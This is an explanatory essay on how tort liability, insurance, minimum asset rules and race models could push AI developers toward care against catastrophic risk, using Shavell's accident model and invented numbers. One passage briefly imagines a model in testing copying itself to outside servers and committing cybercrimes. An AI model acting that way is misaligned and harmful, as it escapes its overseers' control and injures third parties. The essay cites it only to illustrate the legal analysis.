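# Liability and Insurance Rules for Reducing Catastrophic Risk from AI Firms

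## How liability is meant to make firms careful

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. In English-speaking countries it falls mostly under tort law, the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue over a wrong other than a broken contract. For example, a factory that poisons a well has to pay the people who drank from it. Lawyers tend to describe these payments as compensation, while economists also treat them as a deterrent, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to spend money on preventing them.

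Scholars now apply this reasoning to firms that train advanced AI systems, whose accidents could at worst kill very large numbers of people. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, gives the basic argument in a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. When a developer sells a system that harms someone other than the customer, neither the developer nor the customer bears the harm, so the price doesn't reflect it. Economists call such a harm an externality. Liability makes it a cost to the developer. Scholars also discuss insurance, because the damages may exceed a firm's wealth, and regulation, because courts can act only after the harm has occurred.

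The state uses each of these tools to influence a firm that knows more about its own conduct than any official does. Economists call the general theory of this problem mechanism design.

### What the state cannot see

Mechanism design is the study of how to set rules so that self-interested parties with private information produce a chosen outcome. Leonid Hurwicz began the field in 1960 and shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, who developed it further. Most economic theory predicts what people will do in a given institution, such as a market, whereas mechanism design starts with the outcome and looks for an institution that would produce it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), lists as one of the field's typical questions which insurance schemes give the best cover without inviting misuse.

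Suppose a legislature wants an AI developer to take the right amount of care, meaning whatever the firm spends or forgoes to make an accident less likely or less severe. It faces a problem of hidden action, because outsiders see little of the care a firm takes. They do not know, for example, how hard testers tried to break a model before release, or how long managers held back a launch over a doubtful result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, notes that full information about firms' risk management is not public. The legislature also faces a problem of hidden information. The firm may know better than the state how dangerous its system is and what each precaution would achieve, and it has a motive to distort what it tells the state if honesty would bring heavier rules.

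The prize lecture *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007) calls the difficulty of getting people to share hidden information honestly "adverse selection", and the difficulty of getting them to take hidden actions as planned "moral hazard". Insurers use "moral hazard" more narrowly, to mean that people have less reason to take care when someone else bears the loss and cannot fully observe their conduct. A rule is incentive compatible if each party does best by being honest and obedient when the others are too. The state can attach payments only to what it can see: whether an accident happened, how much damage it did, and which documents came out in court.

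Two further limits apply to any such rule. The first is the participation constraint, which requires that taking part make nobody worse off, as *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) puts it. A firm can opt out of tort law only by staying out of the business, so a rule that costs firms more than the activity earns will close the activity down. The second limit is the firm's wealth, because a court cannot take more than the firm has.

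An example from Myerson shows why a manager's wealth matters. A project needs 100 of capital and returns 240 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A diligent manager succeeds half the time. A manager who abuses the position succeeds a quarter of the time and gains a private benefit worth 30. The investors see only success or failure, so they pay the manager a sum *w* on success and seize the manager's assets *A* on failure. Diligence is then worth ½*w* − ½*A* to the manager, and abuse is worth 30 + ¼*w* − ¾*A*. The manager will choose diligence only if *w* + *A* is at least 120, so the less the manager owns, the more the investors must pay on success. If they pay the minimum, 120 − *A*, their expected profit is *A* − 40. They will therefore not finance the project if the manager owns less than 40, even though its expected return under a diligent manager is 120, more than the 100 of capital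 it needs.

### The accident model

The standard economic account of liability is simpler than Myerson's example. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets it out as follows. An injurer spends *x* on care. The probability of an accident is *p*(*x*), which falls as care rises, though each extra dollar buys a smaller reduction than the last. An accident causes harm *H*. Society wants the smallest total of care and expected harm:

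minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

The best level of care, *x*\*, is the point at which one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by one dollar (−*p*′(*x*\*)*H* = 1). Beyond that point, extra care costs more than the expected harm it prevents, so the best level normally leaves some risk in place. The model treats a 1% chance of losing $1,000bn as equal to a certain loss of $10bn. A society that would rather accept the certain loss than take that chance would want more care than *x*\*.

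Imagine an AI firm whose system could cause a catastrophe costing $1,000bn. Weil used the same figure, a trillion dollars, in his own proposal as the line above which harm becomes uninsurable. The firm has three options. Basic care costs nothing extra and leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. Moderate care costs $2bn a year and leaves 0.4%, and high care costs $5bn and leaves 0.05%. The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic is easy to follow:

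| Level of care | Cost of care per year | Yearly probability of catastrophe | Expected harm per year | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $0 | 1% | $10bn | $10bn |
| Moderate | $2bn | 0.4% | $4bn | $6bn |
| High | $5bn | 0.05% | $0.5bn | $5.5bn |

High care is best, but its net benefit is only $0.5bn greater than that of moderate care. Going from basic to moderate care costs $2bn and removes $6bn of expected harm, while going from moderate to high care costs another $3bn and removes another $3.5bn. A fairly small error in the firm's incentives is therefore enough to make it stop at moderate care, which leaves the probability of disaster eight times higher than under high care.

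With no liability at all, the firm looks only at the second column and chooses basic care.

### Paying for all harm: strict liability

Under strict liability the firm must pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Its yearly cost is its spending on care plus the damages it can expect to owe, or *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, which is the same sum that society wants to minimise. In the example the firm compares $10bn, $6bn and $5.5bn and picks high care. Shavell notes that the result also holds if care takes many forms at once, or if care changes the size of accidents as well as their frequency.

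Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm and order the firm to pay for it. It doesn't have to find out what care the firm took or what care would have been best, so the rule works despite hidden action and hidden information. Suppose the firm's engineers know that high care would leave a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, four times the official estimate. High care would then cost society $5bn plus $2bn in expected harm, a total of $7bn, and moderate care would be better at $6bn. A regulator working from the official figure would order high care and waste $1bn a year. A strictly liable firm would choose moderate care without being told to, because it would have to pay the expected damages itself. Weil regards this as liability's main advantage over detailed rules, because neither he nor the government has to know which steps make an AI system safe. He thinks even the leading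 laboratories have no settled answer to that question.

### Paying only for carelessness: negligence

Courts usually apply negligence rather than strict liability, so the injurer pays only if it took less than reasonable care. American lawyers often express this test with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a person who omits a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is smaller than the probability of the accident *P* times the loss *L*. Economists apply the test to each additional increase in care. A firm that stops at moderate care is negligent because spending another $3bn would have reduced expected harm by $3.5bn.

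If the court sets the standard at the best level of care, negligence leads the firm to choose the same level of care as strict liability does. The firm will not exceed the standard, because meeting it already frees the firm from liability. It will not fall below the standard either, because it would then pay for its care and for all expected harm. That total is at least *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*H*, which is more than the *x*\* it would pay by complying. In the example, high care costs the firm $5bn with no liability, while moderate care costs it $6bn and basic care $10bn, including expected liability. Shavell credits the proof that both rules produce the best level of care to a 1973 paper by John Prather Brown.

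But negligence requires far more of the court. The judge or jury must work out the best level of care, establish what the firm actually did, and measure the harm. If they set the standard too low, at moderate care, the firm spends only the $2bn needed to meet it and leaves the public with $4bn a year of expected harm. If they set it too high, requiring a programme that costs $7bn a year, the firm would do better to ignore the standard, take high care, and accept liability, at an expected cost of $5.5bn. A firm that cannot predict how a court will judge its conduct may also take more care than is worthwhile, to leave itself a margin.

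For AI, the hardest part may be the evidence. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal article on tracing fault in AI systems, argues that a developer's failure to carry out rigorous red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, would be strong evidence of a breach of duty. It also argues that an AI system's own internal risk assessments could supply the probabilities and losses used in Hand's formula. That seems plausible for familiar failures. For a catastrophe with no precedent, the assessments may be poor guesses, and a firm that expects to see them in court has some reason not to produce them.

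A negligence standard also leaves out anything the court cannot observe. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of research into safer technology. If courts do not consider how much safety research a firm does when deciding whether it took reasonable care, the firm will invest too little in that research under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, the firm has the right incentive because research that prevents accidents reduces the damages it pays.

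### How much of the activity to do

Besides choosing how carefully to act, a firm chooses how many models to train, how widely to deploy them, and whether to enter a dangerous line of work at all. Shavell's 1980 article made this distinction between care and level of activity central to comparing negligence with strict liability. In his example, a motorist who always drives with due care will still hit a pedestrian now and then. Under negligence she owes nothing when this happens, so she ignores the danger to pedestrians when deciding whether to drive, and she drives too much. Under strict liability she has to pay for the harm, so she takes that danger into account.

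Let *z* be the amount of activity and *b*(*z*) its benefit to the injurer. The socially optimal amount is where the benefit of one more unit equals its full cost, *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*H*, which is the cost of due care plus the expected harm that remains. A strictly liable injurer chooses this amount. An injurer liable only for negligence expands until the benefit of one more unit equals *x*\*, so it does too much of the activity. The excess grows with the remaining expected harm.

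The same difference arises for the AI firm. Suppose that running its system for another year would earn $5.2bn before the cost of care. Under negligence, the firm pays $5bn for high care, owes nothing further, and goes ahead for a gain of $0.2bn. The public bears $0.5bn of expected harm, so society as a whole loses $0.3bn. Under strict liability, the firm faces the full $5.5bn and shuts the system down. The participation constraint is useful in this case because it stops an activity that costs more than it is worth.

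Judges could in principle make the standard of care cover how much of an activity someone does. Shavell says they rarely do because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, and they are badly placed to know. The law instead imposes strict liability on certain activities, such as using explosives and keeping wild animals. Shavell observes that in these cases the injurer is doing something distinctive and dangerous while the victims are going about ordinary life, so it makes sense to give the injurer a reason to limit the activity. Weil would put training and deploying advanced AI systems in the same category.

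The accident model assumes that the injurer receives the whole benefit of its activity, but an AI firm's products may also help people who never pay for them, for instance by speeding up medical research. Under strict liability, such a firm would pay for all the harm it causes but collect only part of the benefit, so it might do too little of the activity. How serious this problem is depends on how much of the benefit goes to others, which the accident model does not determine.

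### Customers and everyone else

The argument for liability is weaker when the victims are the firm's own customers, because they can stop buying from it. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, diners who know how risky each restaurant is add the expected cost of illness to the price of the meal and choose the restaurant with the lowest total. Restaurants with dirty kitchens lose business, so restaurants take proper care even without liability. If diners know only the average risk across all restaurants, a restaurant that cleans up cannot charge more for it, so none cleans up and liability becomes necessary. If diners misjudge even the average, only strict liability also gets them to buy the right number of meals, because the price then includes the risk whether or not they understand it.

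Third parties cannot put market pressure on a firm the way customers can. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) distinguishes large AI accidents that harm customers from those that harm third parties. If a firm uses another company's coding agent and the agent introduces a bug that shuts down a major technology platform, the victim is a customer. The victims are third parties if a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits a string of serious cybercrimes. Trout, who works for a company in the AI insurance business, finds in the economic literature that market pressure provides a good part of the incentive for care that liability is meant to create when accidents harm customers, but much less of it when they harm third parties.

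*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single supplier that sells access to its language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies running chatbots. In the model, the agencies bear the cost when the chatbot gives bad legal advice. The supplier bears none of it directly but still invests in safety, because a safer model is worth more to the agencies and the supplier bargains for a share of the gain. Because it gets only part of the gain, it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The paper covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks.

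Suppose, in the running example, that a tenth of the $1,000bn loss would fall on the firm's customers, who understand the risk perfectly and demand a lower price to match. Lower prices then cost the firm $1bn a year under basic care, $0.4bn under moderate care and $0.05bn under high care. Adding the cost of the care itself brings the totals to $1bn, $2.4bn and $5.05bn, so the firm chooses basic care. Even perfectly informed customers demand a discount only for their own expected losses, and most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not customers.

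### What the result assumes

Economists derive these results for what Trout calls an idealised scenario, in which everyone is rational, uninsured and fully informed, markets have no other failures, and the courts work as intended. The AI firm will choose high care under strict liability only if several conditions hold at once.

The firm must know its risks, at least roughly. If its managers believe that basic care leaves a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, they will see an expected bill of only $1bn and spend nothing. Competition must not distort the choice, as it might if the firm could lose its market to a rival that launches sooner. Victims must be able and willing to sue. Shavell points out that a victim sues only when the harm to him exceeds his legal costs, so his decision may not match society's interest in the lawsuit. Victims must also prove that the firm caused the harm, traditionally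 to a probability above 50%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI harms can be hard to trace to particular design choices when developers, application builders, deployers and users all contributed to them.

The firm must also be able to pay. Strict liability makes the firm's calculation match society's only if the firm's *H* is the full $1,000bn.

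## When the harm exceeds what a firm can pay

If a firm with $200bn in assets causes $1,000bn of harm, a court can take the $200bn and the firm goes bankrupt. The victims bear the other $800bn. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it would owe, even if it can pay a large part of them. Shavell (1986) worked out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this limit changes what the firm does before any accident.

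### How much wealth makes care worthwhile

Let *A* be the firm's assets. Under strict liability the firm now minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) · min(*H*, *A*)

where min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Once the harm exceeds *A*, its size no longer affects the firm's choice. A firm with $200bn expects to pay $2bn a year under basic care, which is 1% of $200bn. Moderate care would cost it $2.8bn in total and high care $5.1bn. It therefore chooses basic care, just as it would with no liability at all, and it would do the same if the catastrophe cost ten times as much.

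Moderate care costs $2bn and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points, so it pays for itself only if 0.6% of the firm's assets exceeds $2bn, which requires assets above about $333bn. High care costs another $3bn and lowers the probability by another 0.35 points, so the extra spending is worthwhile only if the firm's assets exceed about $857bn.

| Firm's assets | Care it chooses | Yearly probability of catastrophe | Total cost to society per year |
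|---|---|---|---|
| Below $333bn | Basic | 1% | $10bn |
| $333bn to $857bn | Moderate | 0.4% | $6bn |
| Above $857bn | High | 0.05% | $5.5bn |

The firm in the example can be $143bn short of the full damages and still choose high care, but only because it has just three options. If it could adjust its spending on care dollar by dollar, any shortfall would reduce its care a little, and a poor enough firm would take no care at all.

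The firm also does too much of the activity. With $200bn in assets, it would run a system that earned $3bn a year but carried a $10bn expected loss, because it would expect to pay only $2bn in damages. The public would bear the other $8bn. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100m in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

Negligence gives a firm that can't pay for the full harm somewhat more reason to take care than strict liability does, because a firm that meets the standard of care avoids liability. If the court sets the standard at high care, the firm compares the $5bn cost of complying with the cost of moderate care plus expected liability, which is $2bn plus 0.4% of its assets. It complies if its assets exceed $750bn, whereas under strict liability it takes high care only if they exceed $857bn. This advantage depends on the court setting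 the right standard and finding out what the firm did.

Some precautions limit the damage from an accident instead of making it less likely, and a judgment-proof firm has even less reason to pay for those. For example, suppose an emergency shutdown system costs $1bn a year and would halve the harm from a catastrophe to $500bn. If the probability of catastrophe stays at 1%, the system reduces expected harm by $5bn a year. A firm with $200bn would lose everything in a catastrophe with or without the system, so it spends nothing on it. The firm would need more than $600bn for the system to be worth its cost. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) shows that a firm that expects to be insolvent after an accident always drops this kind of precaution completely, and may overspend on preventing accidents instead.

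### Paying for care with money at risk

Shavell's model treats care as effort, which leaves the firm's money untouched. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, assumed that care costs cash, and found that a firm facing bankruptcy might then take too much care as well as too little. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simple version of the argument. A firm that has spent *x* on care has only *A* − *x* left to lose, so it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)(*A* − *x*). Its best choice satisfies

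−*p*′(*x*)(*A* − *x*) = 1 − *p*(*x*)

The right-hand side is what one more dollar of care really costs the firm. It is less than a dollar because, with probability *p*, the firm would have lost that dollar to the victims anyway.

The discount equals the probability of an accident, *p*. If *p* is 40%, the firm saves 40 cents on each dollar of care and may overspend as a result. In the running example it saves at most one cent. The firm takes more than the best level of care only if its remaining assets exceed a share 1 − *p* of the harm. When *p* is 0.05%, that share is 99.95%. The two thresholds barely move, from $333.3bn to $332.0bn and from $857.1bn to $858.7bn. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise notes that the effect matters less as accidents become less probable.

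Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, object that Beard's firm keeps spare cash that victims could claim. Shareholders would do better to pay it to themselves as dividends straight away. Each dollar spent on care would then reduce their dividends by a full dollar, and the discount would disappear. Their objection also implies that the firm partly chooses *A*.

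### Evidence from oil, chemicals and waste

The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 in effect removed the dollar limits on shipping companies' liability for spills. Van 't Veld and his co-authors describe shippers preparing to respond by splitting their fleets into companies with one ship each, so that a claim against one tanker could not reach the others. Such companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period came before the Act, so the Act cannot explain the whole rise.

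A company can also hand dangerous work to another firm. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to a small firm run by two former Allied employees. The Environmental Protection Agency later fined the small firm $3.8m for contamination, when it was worth $32 (Alberini and Austin, 1999, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*).

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behaviour across the American economy. They studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure, which gives a company time to move the risky stage of production into a separate firm before claims arrive. Using regressions on small-firm entry from 1967 to 1980, they linked early-1970s changes in liability rules to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because heavier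 liability can also make room for new firms by raising the costs of established ones, even if every firm can pay for the harm it causes.

Later findings are mixed. Alberini and Austin compared toxic spills across states from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states whose clean-up laws held polluters strictly liable rose from 27 to 40. States with worse spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, and after adjusting for this, they found that the rule reduced the severity of spills. However, smaller firms seemed to be taking on riskier processes. A later version of their paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, adds that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) finds that oil companies contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez spill increased their liability. A contractor that cannot pay for accidents takes less care, and the extra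 accidents may cost the hiring company more than it saves by shifting liability.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel 2020) provides the most direct test. Under American law, a parent company is usually not liable for its subsidiary's debts. Before 1998, however, some federal appeals courts made a parent pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic sites if it had controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Other courts already used a narrower standard. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court then imposed a narrow standard nationwide, under which a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility directly.

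Akey and Appel compared plants in regions where the decision gave parents new protection with plants in regions where it changed little, matching plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. Over the next five years, the newly protected group increased its toxic releases to the ground by 5–9% relative to the other group. Its efforts to reduce pollution by changing production processes fell by 15–17%. Output and employment hardly changed, so the plants were taking less care, not just producing more. The increase in releases was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, where a parent's protection is most likely to matter.

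This is good evidence that companies take less care when someone else will bear the cost. But the percentages are a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Ground pollution builds up during ordinary operation and leaves a site to clean up, whereas an AI firm's managers would be responding to an event that may never have happened before.

### Requiring firms to own more

One remedy is to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets before they can carry out the activity. Bank capital rules work in a similar way. In the running example, a minimum of $857bn would ensure that every firm allowed to operate chose high care, and the state would not need to observe how much care firms took.

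A minimum asset requirement also keeps out firms that ought to operate. Shavell's 2005 article gives an example in which an activity has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100, however careful people are. A third of the people gain 15 from the activity and the rest gain 5. Since the expected harm is 10, only those who gain 15 should take part. But anyone who owns less than 50 expects to pay less than 5 in damages, so they take part whether they gain 15 or 5. Requiring assets of at least 50 keeps out the people who gain 5, but it also keeps out those who gain 15 and own less than 50.

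Shavell proves that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the harm. People whose assets almost cover the harm they could cause already behave almost correctly, so excluding them prevents little damage and stops many worthwhile activities. In the AI example, a firm with $200bn in assets might have a system that earns $50bn a year. Even with only basic care, the system would be worth $40bn a year to society after subtracting the expected harm, but an $857bn minimum would shut it down.

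Firms can respond to the rule by raising more capital, which makes the rule less costly and justifies a higher minimum. In a 1995 article by the economist Rohan Pitchford, which Shavell discusses, this extra investment is the rule's only benefit. For the extra capital to help, the owners must leave it in the firm. If they can pay it out as dividends after an inspection, or pledge it to lenders who collect before accident victims do, the firm has less to lose than its accounts show. Posting collateral is one way to address this.

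### Making parents and lenders liable

The law can also make a richer party liable for harm the firm causes. If the AI firm with $200bn is the subsidiary of a company that owns another $800bn, making the parent liable raises the amount at stake to $1,000bn. The parent will then want the subsidiary to take high care, and can require this if it controls the subsidiary.

The case for holding shareholders liable is stronger for parent companies than for ordinary investors. Limited liability lets people own small stakes in many companies without monitoring each one. Akey and Appel note that legal scholars see much less of this benefit when the shareholder is a parent company. Still, lawmakers have sometimes made ordinary investors pay. Before the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks had "double liability", so they could lose more than they had invested if the bank failed.

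A lender usually knows less than a parent, but if it can observe the firm's care, it can charge a careless firm more. Suppose a firm has $335bn, just enough to make moderate care its best choice, and its lender must pay the remaining $665bn after a catastrophe. The lender would charge about $6.7bn a year to cover that risk under basic care, $2.7bn under moderate care and $0.3bn under high care. With the firm's own spending and expected losses included, the totals are about $9.9bn, $6.0bn and $5.5bn, so the firm chooses high care.

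If the lender cannot observe care, lender liability makes the firm less careful. Suppose the lender expects moderate care and charges $2.7bn in advance. The firm then has only $332.3bn left to lose, which is below the $333bn threshold, so it switches to basic care. The lender will foresee this and charge $6.7bn, leaving the firm with even less to lose. The yearly probability of catastrophe therefore rises from 0.4% to 1%.

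Pitchford identified both this effect and an opposing one. Liable lenders may require owners to put more of their own money into the firm, which gives the owners more reason to take care. Shavell summarises Pitchford's result as saying that it is generally best to make lenders liable for only part of the shortfall. Marcel Boyer and Jean-Jacques Laffont reached similar conclusions in 1997. The harmful effect is small when catastrophes are improbable, because the lender's charge is then a small fraction of the firm's wealth. In the example, it changes the choices only of firms that were already very close to a threshold.

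Even when lenders cannot observe how much care a firm takes, their charges can stop it from doing too much of a dangerous activity. A firm that must pay for most of the expected harm will drop projects that earn less than that payment. But lenders and parent companies can also protect themselves. Shavell cites work by James Boyd and Daniel Ingberman showing that liable companies may cut their own capital to limit what they could lose.

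### What an AI developer has to lose

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125bn in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16,000bn. A developer with $200bn could pay for Katrina's damage but only about 1% of the pandemic's cost, and one with $1,000bn could pay about 6%. Friedman concludes that no AI firm could likely cover a catastrophe of this size alone, and proposes that rival AI firms pay the shortfall.

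A developer's market value can be much higher than the amount victims could collect. Much of that value may consist of profits that investors expect in later years, and a catastrophe could wipe those profits out if governments banned the firm's models or customers abandoned them. Suppose a developer worth $900bn, with $100bn in cash and equipment and $800bn in expected profits, causes a disaster that does $1tn of harm. If the disaster wiped out the expected profits, victims could collect $100bn, a tenth of their loss.

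The owners would lose the other $800bn even if nobody sued. The accident model leaves out this loss, which gives the firm a reason to be careful. With $800bn to lose and no liability, the firm would choose moderate care, at an expected cost of $5.2bn, over high care, at $5.4bn. Adding liability for the last $100bn would lead it to choose high care. A valuable developer may therefore be quite careful even though it could compensate very few of its victims.

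But that incentive rises and falls with the share price. If the developer's value dropped from $900bn to $800bn, its best choice under strict liability would again be moderate care. A start-up worth $20bn would have almost no financial reason to prevent the catastrophe. Owners who expect to sell their shares before anything goes wrong also have less reason to prevent it, unless buyers can judge the risk and pay less for the shares. A minimum asset rule meant to compensate victims would have to ignore market value and count only cash and other assets that would keep their value through the disaster.

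### Rescue and extinction

A firm may also expect the government to save it. A likely bailout limits the possible loss and so weakens the firm's reason to take care, an effect Trout calls "charity hazard". If the owners of a $900bn developer expect to keep $600bn of its value after a catastrophe, they have only $300bn at stake and will choose basic care. A rescue has this effect only if it helps the owners. Public money for victims who could not have collected from the firm anyway leaves the owners' losses unchanged, and so does a rescue that keeps the laboratory running but cancels the existing shares.

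A government might have good reasons to keep a developer from failing. Friedman suggests that the firm could be close to a breakthrough in safety, or that its staff and technology could pass to less scrupulous companies or foreign competitors if it failed. But the more convincing these reasons are, the more confidently the firm can expect help. A promise to let the firm fail may not be believable, because the government would have to keep that promise during an emergency.

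If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to award damages or receive them. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the probability of an extinction-level event from AI at 5%. The people who run AI firms would die too, so they have a strong reason to avoid the risk. But they would weigh their own lives against profits that go mainly to them, while everyone else would bear the same risk for a much smaller share of the gain. Damages due after the event cannot correct this, however rich the firm is. A payment could affect the firm's choice only if it were due earlier, while the risk was still building up.

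## Racing firms and the choice of safety research

In the running example, a strictly liable firm that can pay for all the harm saves an average of only $0.5bn a year by choosing high care over moderate care, and competition can easily outweigh that saving. Suppose high care delays the firm's launches, which adds one percentage point a year to the chance of losing a market worth $60bn to a rival. The delay then costs the firm an average of $0.6bn a year. This raises the total cost of high care to $6.1bn a year, compared with $6bn for moderate care, so the firm chooses moderate care even though it would pay for a catastrophe in full.

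Higher damages could offset this. How much higher they must be depends on what the firm thinks will happen if it holds back.

### A catastrophe that both rivals would suffer

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Tan has the United States and China chiefly in mind but applies the reasoning to AI laboratories as well. The player that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The model has five quantities:

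- *V* is the value of the AGI if it is safe.
- *I* is what the leader spends to deploy it.
- π is the probability that it is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
- *D* is the loss that each player suffers if it is unsafe.
- *S* is the follower's share of *V*.

The leader expects to gain (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the follower expects *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*. The term for the catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both, because the follower suffers from an unsafe AGI as much as the leader does. It therefore cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once

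*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

and *D* does not appear in this condition. Let *I* be 10, *D* 200, π 0.9 and *S* zero, so that the winner takes everything. Each player then wants to deploy first as soon as the AGI is worth 11.1. The threshold would still be 11.1 if *D* were 20,000.

Society's threshold comes from adding the two payoffs together, which counts the catastrophe twice and the prize once. Deployment is worthwhile for the two players jointly only if

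*V* > (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*) / π

or 55.6 with these numbers. An AGI worth between 11.1 and 55.6 does more expected harm than good, yet both players want to be the one who deploys it. Below 33.3 the leader expects to lose even by its own reckoning. At a value of 20, for example, the leader expects −12. It goes ahead because it expects −20 if the other player deploys instead. Tan calls the range from 11.1 to 33.3 the "suicide region". A larger *D* raises its upper end and leaves the lower end where it is, so the region grows with the size of the disaster.

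Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive as long as nobody else launches one, so a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to strike. In the AGI race, Tan assumes that a player's rival will deploy, so holding back doesn't give the player the same safety.

### Making the leader pay, or sharing the prize

A payment that only the leader makes does not cancel out. Suppose the leader must pay *K* if the AGI is unsafe, in addition to bearing its own loss. When *S* is zero, the leader's threshold rises to (*I* + (1 − π)*K*)/π. This equals society's threshold when *K* = 2*D*, or 400 in the example.

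A single developer with no rival would need to owe only *D*, the other party's loss, because its own loss would already deter it. In a race, that deterrent disappears because the developer expects to suffer the same loss from its rival's deployment, so its liability must cover that loss too. With five players the same algebra gives 5*D*, and if people outside the race are hurt, the leader must also pay for their losses. Tan's rule is therefore in effect strict liability for the whole harm, with no deduction for the deployer's own loss. The AI firm in the running example would owe the full $1,000bn.

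The other remedy is to give the loser part of the prize. Setting the competitive threshold equal to society's and solving for *S* gives

*S*\* = (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)

which is 20/50, or 0.4. Tan takes the idea from the "windfall clause", a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that AI developers commit in advance to sharing extreme profits. The two remedies can also work together, and a smaller amount of each is then enough:

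| Leader's liability | Follower's share of the prize | Value at which a player deploys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 22.2 |
| 400 | 0 | 55.6 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 18.5 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 55.6 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 55.6 |

As *D* grows, the liability needed grows without limit, while the share needed only approaches one half. But at one half, no firm ever deploys, however valuable the AGI, because the follower gets as much as the leader and pays nothing for it. Tan thinks it is better to share too much than too little, since society can recover from a delay but might not recover from a catastrophe. That argument is weaker for large but survivable disasters, where the benefits lost to delay may be similar in size to the harm.

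### How far the race model holds

Tan's result depends mostly on the assumption that the rival is about to deploy. At a value of 20, both players would get zero if both waited, which is better than −12 or −20. A player confident of its rival's restraint would therefore wait too, and would be more willing to wait the larger *D* was. Tan cites a 2025 RAND study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon that likewise finds that mutual restraint becomes stable when the cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way.

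A model by Fudenberg and Koh also gives *D* a larger role. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it, two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. They can race indefinitely only if the risk is low. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The cancellation therefore describes the last moments of a race between players who distrust each other better than the years before.

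Reliable monitoring would help in those earlier years, because a leader that can see its rival is far behind has no reason to hurry. Tan warns that the same monitoring could set off a sprint near the end, because a player that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system first. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this warning, linking unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to the opponent's behaviour. But these findings came from exploratory analyses, and the players faced only private risks, so the experiment does not test whether people ignore a disaster they would share.

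Tan also assumes that both players lose the same amount. If the leader would lose 200 and the follower 150, the extra 50 does not cancel out, and the threshold rises from 11.1 to 16.7. A developer whose own catastrophe would destroy $800bn of its expected profits would likewise lose more than its rival if the rival's customers stayed. But those customers might leave, because, as Trout points out, an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, would damage the reputation of the whole industry. The more a firm expects to suffer from its rivals' accidents, the less its own market value deters it from going first.

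The winner-takes-all assumption makes both remedies hard to enforce. Tan supposes that the winner gains decisive power over everyone else, including military power, so nobody could make it pay damages or hand over 40% of the prize. Tan's answer for liability is to collect the money before deployment, in a bond or an escrow account. Both remedies are more plausible for a race between companies under one government, where the prize is a large market and courts still work afterwards.

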